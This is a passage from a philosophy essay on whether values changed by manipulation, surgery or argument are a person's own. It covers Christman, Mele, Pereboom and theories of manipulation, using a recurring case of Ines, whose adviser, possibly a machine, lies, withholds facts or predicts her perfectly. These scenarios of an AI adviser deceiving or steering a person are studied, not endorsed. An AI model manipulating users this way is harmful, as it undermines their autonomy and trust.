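One remedy is to let the earlier Ines judge the method that changed her mind. If she judged the new value itself, she would reject it because she held the opposite view, and by that test nobody who reversed a view could count the new one as her own. Christman makes a similar point about love. A person may not want to love someone until she does, but he says her autonomy depends on how she regards the way she came to love, not on whom she loves. The earlier Ines would probably accept a month of honest argument and refuse surgery, which fits most people's intuitions about versions C and E.

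However, an earlier self can be wrong about methods too. Imagine Daniel, whose community taught him that reading outsiders' books is a sin. Snow traps him for a winter in a house with a good library, and out of boredom he begins to read. He argues with the books, rereads the difficult ones, and by spring he values open inquiry. If anyone had described this winter to him the autumn before, he would have done all he could to avoid it. Yet his love of inquiry seems to be his own, and the earlier self who would have prevented it was itself the product of a narrow upbringing. (Consent given in advance would raise the same doubt about whoever gave it.)

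Another remedy is to require reflection away from the adviser. Ines might spend six months without contact with it, among friends who disagree with her. This would expose a value that depended on the adviser's charm or daily pressure, but not one that lasts without further influence. In version E, Ines could reflect for forty years without the surgeon's interference and never lose the value he gave her. Requiring distance can also disqualify too many values. A recovering alcoholic whose commitment to sobriety would collapse without his weekly meeting may still regard that commitment as the most important thing he ever chose.

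A third possible requirement is that nobody altered the faculties Ines uses to reflect, such as her memory, her imagination and her ability to weigh reasons. This would exclude hypnosis, and perhaps an adviser who trained her to ignore her doubts. But a surgeon could change only the value and leave these faculties intact, so that Ines would reason as well as before, but from a value he chose.

If a person's values count among her reflective faculties because she uses them to judge other things, then the sound argument in version C altered her faculties too, and no change in a basic value could meet the requirement. The requirement would also count against a good education, which changes how people weigh reasons, often for the better. To allow for education, the requirement would have to distinguish improving a faculty from corrupting it, which is the problem that Dworkin's procedural independence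 ran into.

None of these remedies is reliable alone, but each would detect some kinds of influence that the others miss. They also suggest that a person's reaction is better evidence when more of her earlier values remain. If the adviser changed only one of Ines's values, she still has her dislike of liars, her love for her children and her sense of what makes a good argument, and any of these could lead her to reject the new value once she knew its history. If the adviser changed these too during the month, her calm acceptance shows very little. Mele's own historical condition relies less on her verdict, since it concerns whether the change bypassed her capacity to control her mental life.

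### Whether estrangement is the right test

Michael Quante doubts that replacing identification with non-alienation was an advance. He points out that a person who reflects on a trait may approve of it, reject it or remain neutral, and that both approval and rejection can be mild or extreme. Christman criticised identification by taking it in its extreme form, wholehearted approval, and then made only the opposite extreme, deep alienation, incompatible with autonomy. These extremes leave out most of ordinary life, in which people half-like some of their traits and mildly regret others.

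"Alienation" is therefore ambiguous in much the same way that Christman found "identification" to be. If any degree of alienation rules out autonomy, his condition is about as demanding as the one he rejected. If only deep alienation rules it out, the condition is too weak. It excludes only people so divided that they can no longer present a reasonably settled self to others, so Ines could intensely dislike her new value and still meet it.

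Quante also denies that rejecting a trait makes a person less autonomous with respect to it, because examining part of oneself and finding it wanting is an exercise of self-government. If she rejects the trait so violently that she can no longer act, her autonomy is reduced by the effects of the rejection, not by the judgement itself. Christman partly answers this by saying that a person lacks autonomy when she repudiates a trait and *also* cannot get rid of it. Quante replies that the inability would then explain her lack of autonomy, and that whether it matters depends on a separate dispute about autonomy and determinism.

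His objection most relevant to Ines's case is that someone has to decide what standard the imagined Ines would use when she reflects. If she uses her own outlook, she may not feel alienated when she should, because the adviser shaped that outlook. If she uses a general standard of what people find acceptable, the result may no longer reflect her particular character and history, which Christman wanted to respect.

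Christman would probably judge a person's values from her own outlook and accept the risk of error. He calls the test "purely subjective" and grants that people routinely misread their own motives, flatter themselves and look for flaws in unwelcome evidence. But he distinguishes two reasons for letting a person speak for her values. The first is that she knows them best, which is often false. The second is that it is her place to adopt them, whatever she knows about their causes. He needs only the second, because he wants to know whose voice should count when citizens settle the principles they will live under.

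This reply gives Ines some protection against her children, but it doesn't show that the value is hers. There can be good reasons to let someone speak for herself even when she may be repeating what an adviser planted, just as courts hear testimony from witnesses who may be mistaken.

The protection is also incomplete, because other people can apply a hypothetical test on her behalf. A review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Christman lets outsiders decide what a person would think if she reflected, when the point was to let her speak for herself, and argues that autonomy requires at least some actual reflection. Ines has reflected plenty, but her children could still insist that she would be horrified if she understood what had happened. Christman conceded in 1993 that such hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant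 accidents can affect the imagined outcome. Ines might react one way if she heard about the lie from a friend, and another if she heard about it from a son who wanted her money.

In 1991, Christman had been less worried about outsiders who claim that a person's beliefs and desires are inconsistent, because he thought it practically impossible for them to know her mind better than she does. That difficulty is a weaker safeguard in lopsided persuasion, where the adviser may be able to predict her reactions to any argument or disclosure. The adviser that gave her the value could then also be the one best placed to say whether she would repudiate it.

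Quante proposes that we stop searching for a complete list of conditions and presume that an adult is autonomous unless someone brings a specific and well-founded challenge. Philosophers and scientists can identify what counts as a challenge, though he doubts that anyone could be certain of having found every kind. On this approach, Ines does not have to prove that she is autonomous. If her children say only that she spent a month with someone cleverer than she is, that is not a sufficient challenge, because the same is true of most students. If they can show that the adviser lied about what philosophers believe, they have a real challenge, and someone must then find out how much the lie contributed. It is less clear what to do if they point out that she checked only a few dozen of the forty thousand steps, since most people accept medical advice after checking far less.

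## Manipulated agents in the free will debate

If Ines's children want to challenge her new value without guessing how she would react to the truth, they need a condition that concerns only how she got it. Philosophers have developed such conditions mainly while arguing about free will. They ask whether anyone can be free and morally responsible if *determinism* is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists say yes and incompatibilists say no. Both sides use stories about manipulated people, because a skilled enough manipulator could give someone whatever state of mind a theory of freedom requires.

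### Ann and Beth

Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains one of the best-known stories about manipulated agents. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, and she has confirmed these values through years of careful reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He tries to persuade her and fails, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers to instil Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase all competing values. Neither woman knows about this. Beth is surprised by her new zeal and concludes that she had grown tired of her old life. When she reflects on her values, she finds that they support a life devoted to philosophy, and she embraces it wholeheartedly.

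Beth now endorses her values as fully as Ann does, but Mele thinks that only Ann's devotion to work is autonomous, because the two have different pasts. The dean had Beth brainwashed only because he had failed to persuade her. The story leaves open whether her devotion would have been autonomous if he had been eloquent enough to succeed.

Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers *bypassed* Beth's capacities for control over her mental life. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, quotes Mele's list of these capacities, which includes adjusting the strength of one's desires to fit one's judgements, mastering motives that would bias one's beliefs, and assessing one's values and changing them if necessary. A process bypasses these capacities if it produces an attitude without engaging them.

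Mele does not think bypassing is enough to make a value alien. On his 1995 account, a person is *compelled* to have a value, and so does not have it autonomously, if:

1. she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life;
2. as a result, she is practically unable to shed it;
3. she did not arrange the bypassing herself; and
4. she has never had other values that would support her identifying with it, apart from values that bypassing also gave her and that she cannot shed.

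People pick up many likes and fears without using their judgement, and the second clause exempts the ones they could get rid of. The third, like Christman's test, makes an exception for people who chose the interference themselves. The fourth rules out self-ratification. Beth endorses her new life on reflection only because the brainwashers also supplied the values she reflects with, so her endorsement does not count.

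The conditions do not mention a manipulator. Mele imagines the same kind of change happening to someone who passes through a strange electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle, and he thinks that person would be no more autonomous than a manipulated one. This agrees with the earlier verdict that a stroke could have given Ines a value that was not hers.

De Marco uses a different example to argue that how people acquire a value matters even if they would accept it. Sadie is a generous woman whose neurosurgeon secretly makes her miserly. The surgeon also weakens, but does not remove, her dislike of acquiring desires through surgery. If she learned the truth, she would resent the operation but would not feel estranged from her miserliness. She could still repudiate the miserliness, so the surgeon has not destroyed her ability to reflect. Sadie therefore passes a test like Christman's. De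 Marco still thinks she is less than fully responsible for her miserly acts, because the values she held before the operation played no part in the change.

Version E clearly meets the first and third clauses, since the surgeon changed Ines's value without engaging her judgement or asking her permission. Whether it meets the second depends on how firmly he fixed the value in place. Whether it meets the fourth is the most doubtful. In version C, the adviser persuades Ines by appealing to something she already finds hard to deny, that a date cannot reduce how much a person counts. If she had the same conviction before the surgery in version E, she already had an attitude that would support the implanted value, and Mele's condition would not apply. That would not prove that the value is hers, since Mele offers only a sufficient condition for compulsion. But it suggests that surgery is less clearly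 alienating when it gives someone a value that she could have reached from her own convictions.

### Mele's later condition

In *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele restated his condition in terms of responsibility. Cyr notes in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* that Mele dropped the notion of "unsheddable values", which had confused his exchanges with the philosopher Michael McKenna. The book's main example is Sally, who had worked so hard to become kind that seriously hurting anyone was no longer an option for her. One day she wakes up with Chuck's values, and that afternoon she kills her neighbour George.

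De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, sets out the new condition. It concerns *direct* responsibility, which does not derive from responsibility for something earlier, as a drunk driver's may derive from his decision to drink. A person is not directly responsible for an action if:

1. for years, until the manipulators intervened, her values ruled out even a desire to do that kind of thing;
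2. she was morally responsible for having had such values;
3. very recent manipulation, which she did not consent to and is not responsible for, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her; and
4. because of this change, either she cannot do otherwise, or the only values that enable her to do otherwise are also implanted and radically unlike those she lost.

The inability in the fourth clause can be the kind expressed in the line attributed to Martin Luther, "Here I stand, I can do no other". Someone with this inability reasons well, but sees the situation so clearly that she cannot bring herself to act differently. Such an inability does not by itself make a value alien. Mele's example is Pat, a father who trained himself over years to put his daughter first and now cannot refuse to borrow money for her education. The sound argument in version C might similarly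 leave Ines unable to treat future people as less important.

The 2019 condition probably does not cover Ines's gift to the trust, even in version E. Her old values ranked people in the distant future below the living, but they did not rule out an occasional wish to leave something for them. Mele would not consider this a counterexample, because he wrote the condition for extreme reversals and left other cases open. But a confident verdict about Sally therefore does not automatically apply to Ines.

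De Marco thinks the condition should cover more cases. His example is Matt, who has worked to become a good father but still has some selfish values. Scientists erase Matt's parental values overnight and implant nothing. The next day he takes out a loan for a car instead of for his daughter's education. He acts only on values he already had, so he satisfies a condition that concerns only how he acquired those values. But De Marco thinks Matt is no more responsible than someone with implanted values, because the scientists changed how strong his selfish values were relative to competing values.

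His revised condition therefore concerns whether the person's earlier values would have kept her from *deciding* to act this way in a similar situation. Ines's old values would presumably have kept her from giving half her savings to people living three centuries from now, so Version E comes much closer to meeting the condition. It may still fail the last clause, because the surgeon left her love for her children intact, and that love may be enough to let her refuse to sign.

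The revision also covers a surgeon who only removes Ines's special concern for the living, so that her faint existing concern for future people decides the matter. An adviser might also weaken that special concern, but by giving her reasons against it.

An implanted value may also become a person's own over time. De Marco imagines Jim, a high-school basketball star whose rivals pay a neuroscientist to give him a moderate desire to play soccer. He takes up the game, thinks carefully about committing to it, and becomes a professional. Many years later, already rich, he signs with a team that serves as propaganda for a brutal dictatorship. Hardly anyone would excuse that decision on the grounds that his interest in soccer was implanted.

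De Marco suggests that people can become responsible for acting on implanted values if they have the opportunity to assess and sustain them. A morning's reflection can't be enough, because Beth would then have qualified almost at once. In his 2019 paper, he proposes that the reflection should engage attitudes the person held before the manipulation. If this also works for authenticity, Ines could make the value in version E her own by testing it over the years against what she still cares about. The surgeon would need to have left enough of her earlier outlook for this test to be meaningful.

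### From manipulation to determinism

Incompatibilists use manipulation for a more ambitious purpose. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, which he developed in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and later books, begins with an obviously manipulated person and moves by small steps to an ordinary one. In each case, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons. He also meets the main compatibilist conditions: he acts in character, approves of the desire that moves him, responds to reasons, and can regulate his behaviour by moral considerations. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, describes the four cases:

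- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain remotely. Just before he deliberates, they press a button that makes his reasoning more self-interested, and this guarantees that he decides to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They do not interfere directly with his decision.
- **Case 3.** Plum's home and community trained him rigorously, with the same effect on his reasoning.
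- **Case 4.** Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world, and his selfish reasons cause him to kill White.

The argument has two premises:

1. Plum is not morally responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between Cases 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 can explain in a principled way why he would be responsible in the later case but not in the earlier one.

Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and that the same reasoning applies to everyone else in a deterministic world. Someone might object that other people control Plum in the earlier cases but not in Case 4. Pereboom answers that Plum still wouldn't be responsible if a machine that had formed by chance manipulated him instead. He thinks Plum lacks responsibility in every case because factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

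Mele's *zygote argument*, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), involves no interference with an existing person. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, so she can work out exactly which zygote to create in a woman named Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, a rational man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he deliberates, judges a certain action to be best, and performs it, bringing about the event that Diana wanted. The argument runs:

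1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

Mele presents this as a challenge for compatibilists without endorsing it. Ernie differs from Beth and Sally in that he never had other values for Diana to erase. Cyr explains that Mele uses this difference to argue that a compatibilist can hold Ernie responsible and still excuse Sally. This argument undermines Frankfurt's suggestion that anyone who accepts the influence of ordinary circumstances must also accept a manipulator's. Ines is more like Sally in this respect, since she already had a settled view when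 someone changed it.

### The hard-line reply

McKenna introduced the names for the two main compatibilist replies. A *hard-line reply* rejects the first premise and holds that the manipulated person may be responsible. McKenna's 2008 paper on the four cases takes them in reverse, starting with an ordinary person in a deterministic world. It is not obvious that this person lacks responsibility, because that is what the two sides disagree about. If Pereboom is right that there are no relevant differences between the cases, it is not obvious that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1 either. McKenna does not have to prove that Plum is responsible, only that Pereboom is not entitled to assume he isn't.

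The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of response as biting "a fairly large bullet". Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, tries to make it more acceptable using another of Mele's stories, in which manipulators turn a woman named Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If Beth then maliciously injures someone, Talbert thinks the victim can reasonably resent her, because blame is a response to the ill will people show in their actions, and the victim can recognise that ill will without knowing how Beth came to have it.

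This plausibly explains why a victim might be angry, but it does not show that the value behind the action is Beth's own. Talbert acknowledges that someone could grant that a manipulated person acts from ill will and still deny that the ill will is properly hers. The same distinction applies to Ines's gift in version E.

Even McKenna gives history a role. De Marco quotes his later requirement that any value a person cannot shed when she acts must have a history in which she had the opportunity to "critically assess, endorse, and sustain" it. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021), McKenna offers a minimal positive requirement of this kind, that the person had a real chance to use her judgement. He presents it as an alternative to Mele's negative requirement, which is only that a certain kind of interference did not happen.

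### The soft-line reply

A *soft-line reply* rejects the second premise and finds a relevant difference between the cases. Pereboom points out in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that the compatibilist must then name a plausible condition on responsibility that some of the manipulated agents fail to meet. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a responsible person must own the *mechanism* she acts on, which is the process that leads to her action, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism must also respond adequately to reasons.

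On their account, people come to own a mechanism by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. Taking responsibility has three parts. A child learns that her choices affect the world. She comes to accept that other people can fairly praise or blame her for how she uses this power. And she bases both beliefs on appropriate evidence, such as her experience of acting and being held to account. Once she has taken responsibility for ordinary deliberation, she owns it on later occasions without thinking about it again. If scientists stimulate her brain to produce a decision, the decision comes from a different mechanism, one she has never taken responsibility for. The third requirement is meant to rule out cases where the scientists have also implanted the sense of ownership.

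Pereboom replies that Plum owns his mechanism about as much in Case 1 as in Case 2. The press of a button makes his reasoning more selfish, but he still does the reasoning, and it is hard to say how much change turns one mechanism into another. Fischer and Ravizza's condition is also about owning a way of reasoning, not owning every value one acquires by using it. A person can take full responsibility for how she deliberates and still acquire a value through deliberation that someone else has rigged.

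Other soft-line critics think Case 1 goes wrong at an earlier point. Demetriou argues in *The Soft-line Solution* that Pereboom leaves the neuroscientists' causal role ambiguous, and that every coherent way of specifying it invites either a hard-line or a soft-line reply. Buckareff argues that the neuroscientists prevent Plum from exercising intentional agency at all. He compares Case 1 to Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and produces the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body moves as he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist decided that it should. Buckareff thinks Plum's decision similarly depends on people who can guarantee the outcome by intervening directly in his brain.

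If he is right about direct intervention, the surgeon, not Ines, changed her mind in version E. But the surgeon does not intervene again when she signs the trust a week later. She reads the document, considers her children's objections and decides. She can therefore have signed it intentionally even though she did not acquire the value intentionally.

### How ordinary people judge manipulated agents

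These arguments rely on intuitions about strange cases, and psychologists have tested which features of the cases produce those intuitions. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven online experiments in the United States, each with 480 participants after exclusions. They wrote six stories in which a chain of events ends in someone's death. In one, a businessman at a café deliberately knocks over a table and kills a man.

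In the first experiment, some participants read that a tourist on top of a skyscraper had dropped a pill into the businessman's coffee as part of a plan to kill Cedric. The drug made the businessman want to kill someone. Others read that a pigeon had accidentally dropped a nut into the coffee, and that the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded by the splash. Participants rated his moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Across all six stories, people who killed deliberately scored an average of 3.52 if someone had manipulated them in this way and 5.74 if the cause was not human.

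The later experiments tested the features of manipulation separately. It made no significant difference whether the first cause was a human being, acted intentionally, or foresaw what the second person would do. The second person's score fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53, when the first person intended the second person's action. In the seventh experiment, the first person always planned the death, and only the method varied. The tourist used either the drug or a nut, knowing that the businessman would kill to avoid the hot coffee. Deliberate killers averaged 3.63 when the method bypassed their reasoning and 5.42 when it only changed their surroundings. Their scores for free will alone were 2.78 and 5.23.

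Murray and Lombrozo conclude that bypassing is the main reason people excuse manipulated agents, and that this weakens arguments like Pereboom's. The average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only when the manipulator used bypassing, but determinism does not by itself involve bypassing. If the first premise describes a case that ordinary people would excuse, the second premise leaves out the feature that would lead them to excuse it.

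The comparison has a weakness that matters for Ines. The businessman who reacts to the nut is already willing to kill to avoid a scalding, while the drug gives the other businessman a new desire to kill. Participants may have been responding to the new desire as much as to the method that produced it. An adviser who wins an argument changes a person's values by engaging her reasoning, and none of the stories describes values changed in that way.

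Other evidence also suggests that people take an agent's history into account. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, found in three experiments that a substantial number of participants did not hold agents responsible if they had been manipulated in the past, contrary to some previous research.

### What carries over to argument

Little of this debate is about conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that few philosophers have explored how global manipulation relates to everyday manipulation, and Todd Long is one of the two exceptions it names. Global manipulators use extraordinary means, and philosophers mostly ask whether their victims are responsible for what they do afterward. Ines's case differs in both respects, because her adviser only talks to her and her children want to know whether the new value is her own.

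The hard-line reply gives no reason to treat surgery differently from argument, because it allows that Ines may be responsible whichever way she changed. Pereboom's conclusion gives no reason either, because if determinism is true, factors beyond her control produced her value in versions B, C and D just as they did in version E. But Pereboom is concerned with responsibility in the sense of deserving praise or blame. A person might lack that while some of her values were still more her own than others, so the claim that a deterministic world contains no authentic values needs a further argument.

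Mele's requirement separates surgery from argument. In version E, the surgeon bypassed Ines's capacities for control, whereas in versions B, C and D she listened, raised doubts, and could have rejected what she heard. Fischer and Ravizza's account makes the same division, because ordinary deliberation is a mechanism she took responsibility for long ago, and so does Buckareff's objection to direct intervention. All three support the intuition that version E is different, but none gives a clear reason to distinguish the short argument in C from the selective facts in B or the forty thousand steps in D.

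McKenna's positive requirement could go further, since a person can use her judgement without having much opportunity to assess what matters. In version C, Ines could examine every step. In version D, she could examine a small sample and form an opinion of the adviser's reliability, but she could not assess most of the argument. In version B, she could assess the facts she heard, but the conversation left out the case for special duties. She could have looked it up, so she had the opportunity in a weak sense. Whether that is enough depends on how substantial the opportunity has to be, a question De Marco says theories of this kind have yet to answer.

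The contrast between surgery and argument would be harder to maintain if an adviser could predict Ines perfectly. Suppose it knew how she would reply to each sentence and could steer her to either conclusion with certainty. It would then control the result as surely as Pereboom's neuroscientists do. Mele could answer that this control isn't a problem as long as Ines reaches the conclusion through her own capacities, since a sound proof also guarantees agreement. But a proof guarantees agreement only with the conclusion it supports, whereas this adviser could have led Ines to the opposite view just as easily.

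Ann and Beth's dean could have used such an adviser instead of brainwashers. If it had persuaded Beth to give up the life she had defended for years and work as Ann does, she would hold the same values the brainwashers gave her, and just as warmly. Mele's condition would not count those values as imposed if the adviser had engaged her capacities for control. Applying the condition requires knowing whether an adviser can bypass those capacities while appearing to engage them.

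## Influence that works through a person's reasoning

Under Mele's bypassing condition, the values that brainwashers gave Beth are not authentically hers. But most manipulators in ordinary life work by talking to people, as Ines's adviser does in versions A, B and C. If they can manipulate people without bypassing their reason, then under a theory whose only test is bypassing, Ines's values are authentic in version A, where her adviser lies, as well as in version C, where the adviser argues honestly.

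### Three versions of bypassing

On the strictest version, an influence bypasses reason only if it produces behaviour without any deliberation. Hypnosis would qualify, as would subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this standard leaves out most of what people call manipulation. Its entry opens with ten common tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement, and none of them completely prevents the victim from deliberating.

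Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, makes a similar point with a case called Election. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture in his speeches although he is very sceptical that God exists. His listeners infer that he is like them, which gives them an apparent reason to vote for him. Jones depends on his listeners' reasoning, because the trick would fail on anyone who couldn't draw the inference.

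A second version requires only that the victim not notice the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that a person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This covers a surgeon who tells patients that 90 percent survive an operation, rather than that 10 percent die, because patients who hear the survival rate are more likely to agree to it.

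However, some manipulators act openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows another of Gorin's examples, in which two colleagues are competing for one promotion and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of wanting her to relapse. Klenk adds that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a customer sees through a car dealer's appeal to his pride, the view implies that the dealer never manipulated him. Defenders of the view could reply that *trying* to hide an influence is enough, but that wouldn't cover the colleague who offers the drinks, who makes no attempt to hide anything.

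The third version counts any non-rational influence as bypassing, even if the person notices it and keeps deliberating. This is too broad. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may persuade a smoker through fear without telling him anything new, but they don't obviously manipulate him. A job applicant who wears a suit doesn't obviously manipulate the interviewer either, though one day's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is like. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often accept what a credible source tells them without consciously reasoning about it.

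A defender of the theory could reply that fear of lung disease is a reasonable response to smoking, so appealing to that fear engages reason. But then the defender has to explain which emotional appeals are reasonable, and that is close to the question the theory was supposed to answer.

Version A is also a problem for this third version. The adviser's claim that every philosopher has abandoned Ines's old view looks like a good reason, and she would be sensible to take it seriously if it were true. The fault is in what she was told, and her reasoning may be working well.

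### Good reasoning in the wrong hands

Gorin offers a counterexample to the view that manipulators engage people's reason but subvert it. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life would be pointless if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them through carefully, accepts them and takes his own life. James has manipulated him, yet nothing interfered with Jacques's ability to reason from his own beliefs and values.

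One could object that James exploited his cousin's mistake about what makes life worth living, whereas reasoning is supposed to lead people to what they really have reason to do. Gorin therefore offers a case without any mistake. A man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything you learned from him was true and useful. Gorin thinks the man was still manipulating you, and concludes that people can manipulate others with good reasons and sound arguments alone.

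One could object that the man's arguments belonged to a plan to deceive, so he was only preparing to manipulate you and never did. In another of Gorin's examples, the plan succeeds. A candidate named Green cares only about global warming, argues persuasively for whichever other policies are popular, and once elected pursues climate measures that most of her voters oppose. But Green also concealed how much the climate mattered to her. Both cases show that a sound argument can be part of a manipulative scheme. If the adviser in version C has no further plan and hides nothing, they are weaker evidence that it manipulates Ines.

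### Accounts that let manipulation use reason

The oldest of the main rivals to the bypassing account treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, for instance, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Manipulating someone means trying to move her levers away from their ideal settings. This can be done by lying, by making a true remark meant to distract, or by leaving something out, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of each donation is spent on salaries.

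Noggle's definition uses the *influencer's* ideal of what the other person should believe, want or feel. He models this on lying, since someone who says something false but believes it has not lied. So if you describe starving children vividly because you think I give their suffering too little weight, you are not manipulating me, even though you are trying to change my emotions. The definition also implies that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this and condemns the racist for other reasons. In a 2025 book he widened the theory to include pressure such as nagging, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgement.

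Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". The manipulator chooses whatever will work, and gives a good reason only when that happens to work best.

Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators exploit a person's practical agency, her capacity to work out what to do and act on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that they interfere with her attempt to respond to her reasons so that she falls short, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. This explains why con artists need victims who are trying to make a sensible decision. The encyclopedia's objection is that the account is hard to assess until it specifies what "reasons" means, since the word can refer to the reasons a person would recognise or the ones she really has, among other things.

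Klenk's 2021 account doesn't require any intention to lead the victim astray. A person acts manipulatively if:

1. she uses some method to get someone else to do, think or feel something; and
2. she disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for it.

Klenk first called such influence careless and later preferred "indifferent", since manipulators often plan carefully. A shop owner might let software test many website designs and automatically adopt the one that sells most. If the winning page tricks customers, the owner never intended to trick anybody, but she didn't care how the page worked as long as it increased sales.

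The difference matters if Ines's adviser is a machine. On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer believes about the ideal settings, and a machine may have no beliefs or intentions of the right kind. Klenk suggests looking at how the system functions instead. If a system selects messages because they change people's minds, and not because they show people reasons, it functions manipulatively whether or not anyone meant it to.

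### Normal reasoning on selected information

On all these accounts, a victim's reasoning can work normally on whatever information someone supplies. Todd Long called this kind of influence *information manipulation* in the title of a 2014 essay. His earlier *Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness, Moral Responsibility, and Manipulation* addressed the problem that manipulation poses for theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's.

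Suppose a hospital director has to close one of two clinics. Her deputy wants the northern one closed, so he forwards every complaint about it and none about the southern one. All the complaints are accurate. She reads them closely, weighs them fairly and closes the northern clinic. The deputy controlled the outcome by choosing what she read, but he did not change how she decides. Her deliberation is as much her own as it ever was, and it responds to reasons so well that different complaints would have led her to a different decision.

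This doesn't change the director's values. She wanted to keep the better clinic, and if she discovers the missing letters, she will judge them by the same standard and probably regret her choice. But in version B, selected information changed one of Ines's values. If she hears about special duties later, she will consider them as someone who already cares equally about future people. The missing letters can therefore correct the director's mistake more easily than the missing argument can restore the values Ines would otherwise have had.

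Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a kind of selection that a well-meaning person could easily practise. Anna, who is firmly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that would probably make him doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she keeps the facts to herself. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions for it:

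1. the persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim;
2. the persuader believes that the claim is true and justified;
3. the persuader knows of accurate information or an argument that the listener might treat as important evidence against it;
4. the persuader deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead the listener; and
5. the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

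Because of the last condition, a salesperson who mentions only a car's good points is not a rational manipulator, and neither is a barrister when the court has told jurors that its rules exclude some evidence. Anna would not be one either if she had ten minutes and spent them on the points she considered most important, or if she knew that Bob had already heard the facts and could raise them himself.

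Breakey thinks that rational manipulation wrongs Bob even if Anna's conclusion is correct. It works only while he doesn't know about it, so he can't have agreed to it. It also leaves him with a belief he might abandon as soon as he learns the missing facts, and it doesn't fix whatever weakness in his reasoning worried Anna.

### What the accounts say about Ines

The accounts disagree about whether the adviser manipulated Ines.

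| Account | A: false claims | B: selected truths | C: short, sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberation | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless she could easily have caught the lie | Only if a hidden omission is enough | No |
| Non-rational influence | Doubtful, since expert agreement is a sensible reason | Perhaps, through the descriptions of suffering | No |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Yes | Only if the adviser thought it was distorting her view | No, if the adviser thinks the argument sound |
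| Failing to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Yes, if it chose the facts only for their effect | Only if a bad argument would have served it as well |
| Making her fall short (Renzo) | Yes | Only if it meant her to respond badly to her reasons | No |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes | Yes, if it didn't care whether the facts revealed reasons | Only if it was equally indifferent |
| Withheld evidence (Breakey) | No, this is ordinary deception | Yes, if it was sincere and she didn't expect the omission | No |

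Version A is manipulation on every account that allows manipulation to work through reasoning, except Breakey's, which is about a different fault. On Renzo's account, it is manipulation even if Ines ends up with the correct value, because she would have adopted it for a bad reason. The accounts disagree about Version B because the description of the case leaves out what the adviser believed.

Suppose first that the adviser is sincere. It thinks special duties are irrelevant, since a father can owe more to his own daughter without believing that other children count for less. It expects Ines to confuse these two ideas, so it never mentions the duties, and it describes the suffering of future children because it thinks she has neglected them. This is honest counsel by Noggle's standard. Renzo's account also seems to clear the adviser, since the adviser wants her to respond better to her reasons.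 But the adviser fits Breakey's definition almost perfectly.

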